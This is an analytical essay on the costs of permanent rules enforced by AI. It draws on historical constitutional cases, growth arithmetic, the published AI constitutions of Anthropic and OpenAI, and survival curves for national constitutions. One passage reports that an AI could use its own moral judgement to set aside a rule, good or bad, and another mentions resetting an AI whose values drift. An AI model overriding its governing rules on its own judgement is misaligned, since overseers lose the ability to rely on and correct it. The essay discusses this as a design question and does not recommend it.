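The measured harm of a rule stops when people escape it, so it understates the harm a rule would do if nobody could escape it. The slave-trade clause is the worst case. In the twenty years before the ban, traders landed about 4,400 people a year directly from Africa. At that rate, a permanent clause would have let them bring another 250,000 by 1865. At South Carolina's rate during its last four years of legal trade, the figure would be almost a million. States might have banned the trade themselves, and the approaching deadline probably raised the later rate. But if AI systems had enforced the clause,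 Congress could not have ended the trade even in 1865.

How fast the cost of a rule like Portugal's builds up depends on whether it lowers output once or slows growth. If a policy makes an economy 2 per cent smaller than it would otherwise be, people lose 2 per cent each year for as long as the policy lasts. If it reduces annual growth from 3 per cent to 2.5 per cent, output will be 6 per cent lower after 13 years, 39 per cent lower after a century and 62 per cent lower after two. Nobody has shown that Portugal's rule had either effect, and 13 years would be too short to distinguish the two effects with much confidence.

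An AI system that enforced only the $4 limit would have kept the injustice fully in place, and the frozen annuity would have kept losing value. After another 150 years of 2 per cent inflation, $4 would buy about what one cent bought in 1875.

Longer lives could make pension promises much more expensive even if the wording stayed the same. A $20,000 pension that rises by 3 per cent a year, as many do in Illinois, reaches about $42,000 after 25 years of retirement and $384,000 after a century. With 2 per cent inflation, the second figure is worth about $53,000 in today's money. Death has always limited how long the state pays each person, but MacAskill expects that AGI could lead to medicine that largely eliminates ageing. The state would then owe rising pensions to a growing number of people unless they went back to work.

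People have also used exits to escape good rules. Strict enforcement of the Fifteenth Amendment would have protected Black voters in the South from 1870 instead of 1965. Strict enforcement of Honduras's ban on presidential re-election would have kept Juan Orlando Hernández off the ballot in 2017. The record therefore understates both the good and the harm that permanent rules could do. A list of bans on atrocities might gain more from reliable enforcement than it lost from having no exit, but only if the drafters had chosen the bans well.

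### Where AI interpreters might do better

An AI system that understood a rule's purpose could avoid some of the problems in the table. If Americans could ask the drafters of the Seventh Amendment whether they cared about the exact figure of twenty dollars or about keeping small claims away from juries, they could update the threshold without an amendment. The negotiators of the Robinson treaties could have explained when they expected the annuity to rise. Drafters who could still be consulted might also have stopped the Turkish court from turning a clause about republican government into a ban on headscarves.

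That would help when the wording or the courts are at fault, but it would make a bad purpose harder to escape. John Rutledge demanded protection for the slave trade in 1787, and his stored mind would presumably have gone on demanding it. The small states deliberately sought equal votes in the Senate, and Cyprus's drafters intended the separate majorities that stopped the government from renewing taxes. In these cases an interpreter would give the wrong answer by faithfully following the drafters' intentions.

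A stored mind might instead be persuaded by later arguments, which would restore some flexibility. But Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that it can be hard to tell a sensible response to new information from a drift in values. A cautious institution could treat any change of mind about slavery as a malfunction and reset the system.

Economic growth makes some permanent promises easier to keep, such as payments fixed in real terms. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing at 3 per cent a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. Finnveden and colleagues write that a very rich society might find it easy to pay for stable institutions while everyone still lived well. But growth does not reduce the cost, as a share of the economy, of a rule that blocks improvements. If such a rule makes the economy 1 per cent smaller, it still costs 1 per cent after two centuries,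 which is about 360 times the original amount.

Goldstein and Salib also give a reason to keep a way out of the rules. They argue that democracy works partly because voters can notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge without knowing which policy is best. This ability is worth more when the future is uncertain and when mistakes could last a long time. They expect the far future to be more uncertain than any past era, and think that without democracy bad policies could last longer then, for example under dictators with very long lives.

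Even so, Goldstein and Salib would put some rules beyond the reach of ordinary majorities. AI systems are easy to copy, so if each had a vote, whoever could buy the most computing power could control an election. They suggest capping AI systems' total share of votes, or placing some decisions outside ordinary lawmaking, as the US Bill of Rights does. This is an argument for entrenchment but not for unamendable clauses, since the Bill of Rights can be amended.

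### Today's AI constitutions

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, and OpenAI publishes a similar document called the Model Spec. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) explains that both companies use these texts in training and give them priority over other instructions. But no public vote approved them, and no independent court settles disputes about what they mean.

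The documents AI companies write to govern their models are not entrenched either. *The Enlightened Absolutists* (2026), an essay by a political economist who studies constitutional design, points out that Anthropic writes, interprets and enforces its constitution and "can rewrite it tomorrow". Anthropic calls the constitution a "living document", according to TechInformed's *Anthropic unveils new constitution to guide Claude's behaviour*. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, describes major changes that OpenAI made to its Model Spec within about a year of the first version. A company can make such changes without anyone else's vote, so these documents are easier to amend than an ordinary law.

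Models do not always follow the documents either. OpenAI wrote in the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec* that its released models did not yet fully reflect the text. Training an AI system on a constitution clearly influences how it behaves, but that is some way from the perfect and permanent enforcement that MacAskill describes.

McMullan and Frazier report that Anthropic's document allows for cases in which Claude judges part of it to be unethical, while OpenAI's requires models always to follow its commands. If people used Anthropic's approach for a permanent guarantee, the AI system could use its own moral judgement to set aside a bad rule, but it could also set aside a good one.

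*The Enlightened Absolutists* proposes that Anthropic set up an external board of five to seven people, perhaps with the power to delay a model's release by 90 days. This would add a veto player for decisions the company now makes alone. The essay argues that AI constitutions bind their authors too little, so their record so far can show hardly anything about the cost of rules that bind too tightly.

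### Stretching the figures to a thousand years

The oldest national constitution in force is 237 years old, so any estimate for a thousand years depends on a choice of curve. Researchers who study survival often use the Weibull curve, in which the share still alive after *t* years is

*S*(*t*) = exp[−(*t*/*λ*)^*k*]

The scale *λ* is a number of years, and the shape *k* determines how a constitution's risk of ending changes with age. If *k* is below 1, the risk falls as the constitution gets older. In the data of Elkins and colleagues, half of constitutions ended within 18 years and about 19 per cent lasted 50. The Weibull curve through these two points has a shape of about 0.86 and a scale of about 28 years. On that curve, 0.4 per cent of constitutions survive 200 years and fewer than one in a billion survive 1,000.

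More constitutions have already reached 200 years than the curve predicts. The Local's *Norway's constitution beats US rival* (2014) lists the three oldest as those of the United States (1789), Norway (1814) and the Netherlands (1815), all of which are now more than 200 years old. The curve would predict three survivors only if countries had adopted almost 700 constitutions by 1826, and Elkins and colleagues counted only 792 in the whole period to 2006.

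A Weibull curve also cannot rise and then fall, although the risk that Elkins and colleagues report in their book does exactly that. A log-logistic curve can. The one that passes through the same two points is

*S*(*t*) = 1 / [1 + (*t*/18)^1.42]

| Share of constitutions still alive | After 100 years | After 200 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull curve | 5% | 0.4% | Less than one in a billion |
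| Log-logistic curve | 8% | 3% | 0.3% |

The two curves agree exactly at 18 and 50 years, but by 1,000 years they differ by a factor of several million. Small changes in the data matter much less; using the book's median of 19 years instead of 18 only moves the Weibull figure at 200 years from 0.4 to 0.3 per cent.

Both curves also combine very different countries. Suppose half of all constitutions faced a constant risk of ending that gave them an average life of 10 years, as in Africa, and the other half faced a lower constant risk that gave them 32 years, as in western Europe. Among those that reached age 50, 97 per cent would come from the second group. The average risk would fall with age even though no constitution had become safer.

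A larger problem is that these curves describe constitutions that people could overthrow or replace. AI enforcement is meant to prevent that, so the curves are not forecasts for AI-enforced rules. They would underestimate how long a rule would last if enforcement succeeded, but might overestimate it if AGI caused a century of change in ten years and enforcement failed.

The chance that a rule becomes harmful can be calculated separately from the chance that it ends. If a rule has a 0.5 per cent chance of becoming harmful each year, it has a 39 per cent chance of doing so within a century and a more than 99 per cent chance within a millennium.

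The second figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the risk never falls. If the risk halved every century, as it might if society settled down after a burst of inventions, the chance of the clause ever turning costly would level off at about 63 per cent. Uncertainty about the clause itself also matters. If drafters think a clause is equally likely to never become harmful or to carry a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the average risk in the first year is still 0.5 per cent, but the chance of trouble is 32 per cent over a century and only 50 per cent over a millennium.

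Nobody has measured the 0.5 per cent either. It is an illustration, and the true figure is probably far lower for a ban on torture than for a rule about who owns industry. The calculation is more useful for comparing rules that can be removed with permanent ones. Suppose the risk stays at 0.5 per cent a year and a clause that becomes harmful remains so. If the clause can never be removed, people should expect about two harmful years over 30 years and about 800 over 1,000 years. If they could remove it within fifteen years of its becoming harmful, roughly as long as Portugal and Germany took to change their rules, they would have at most fifteen harmful years.
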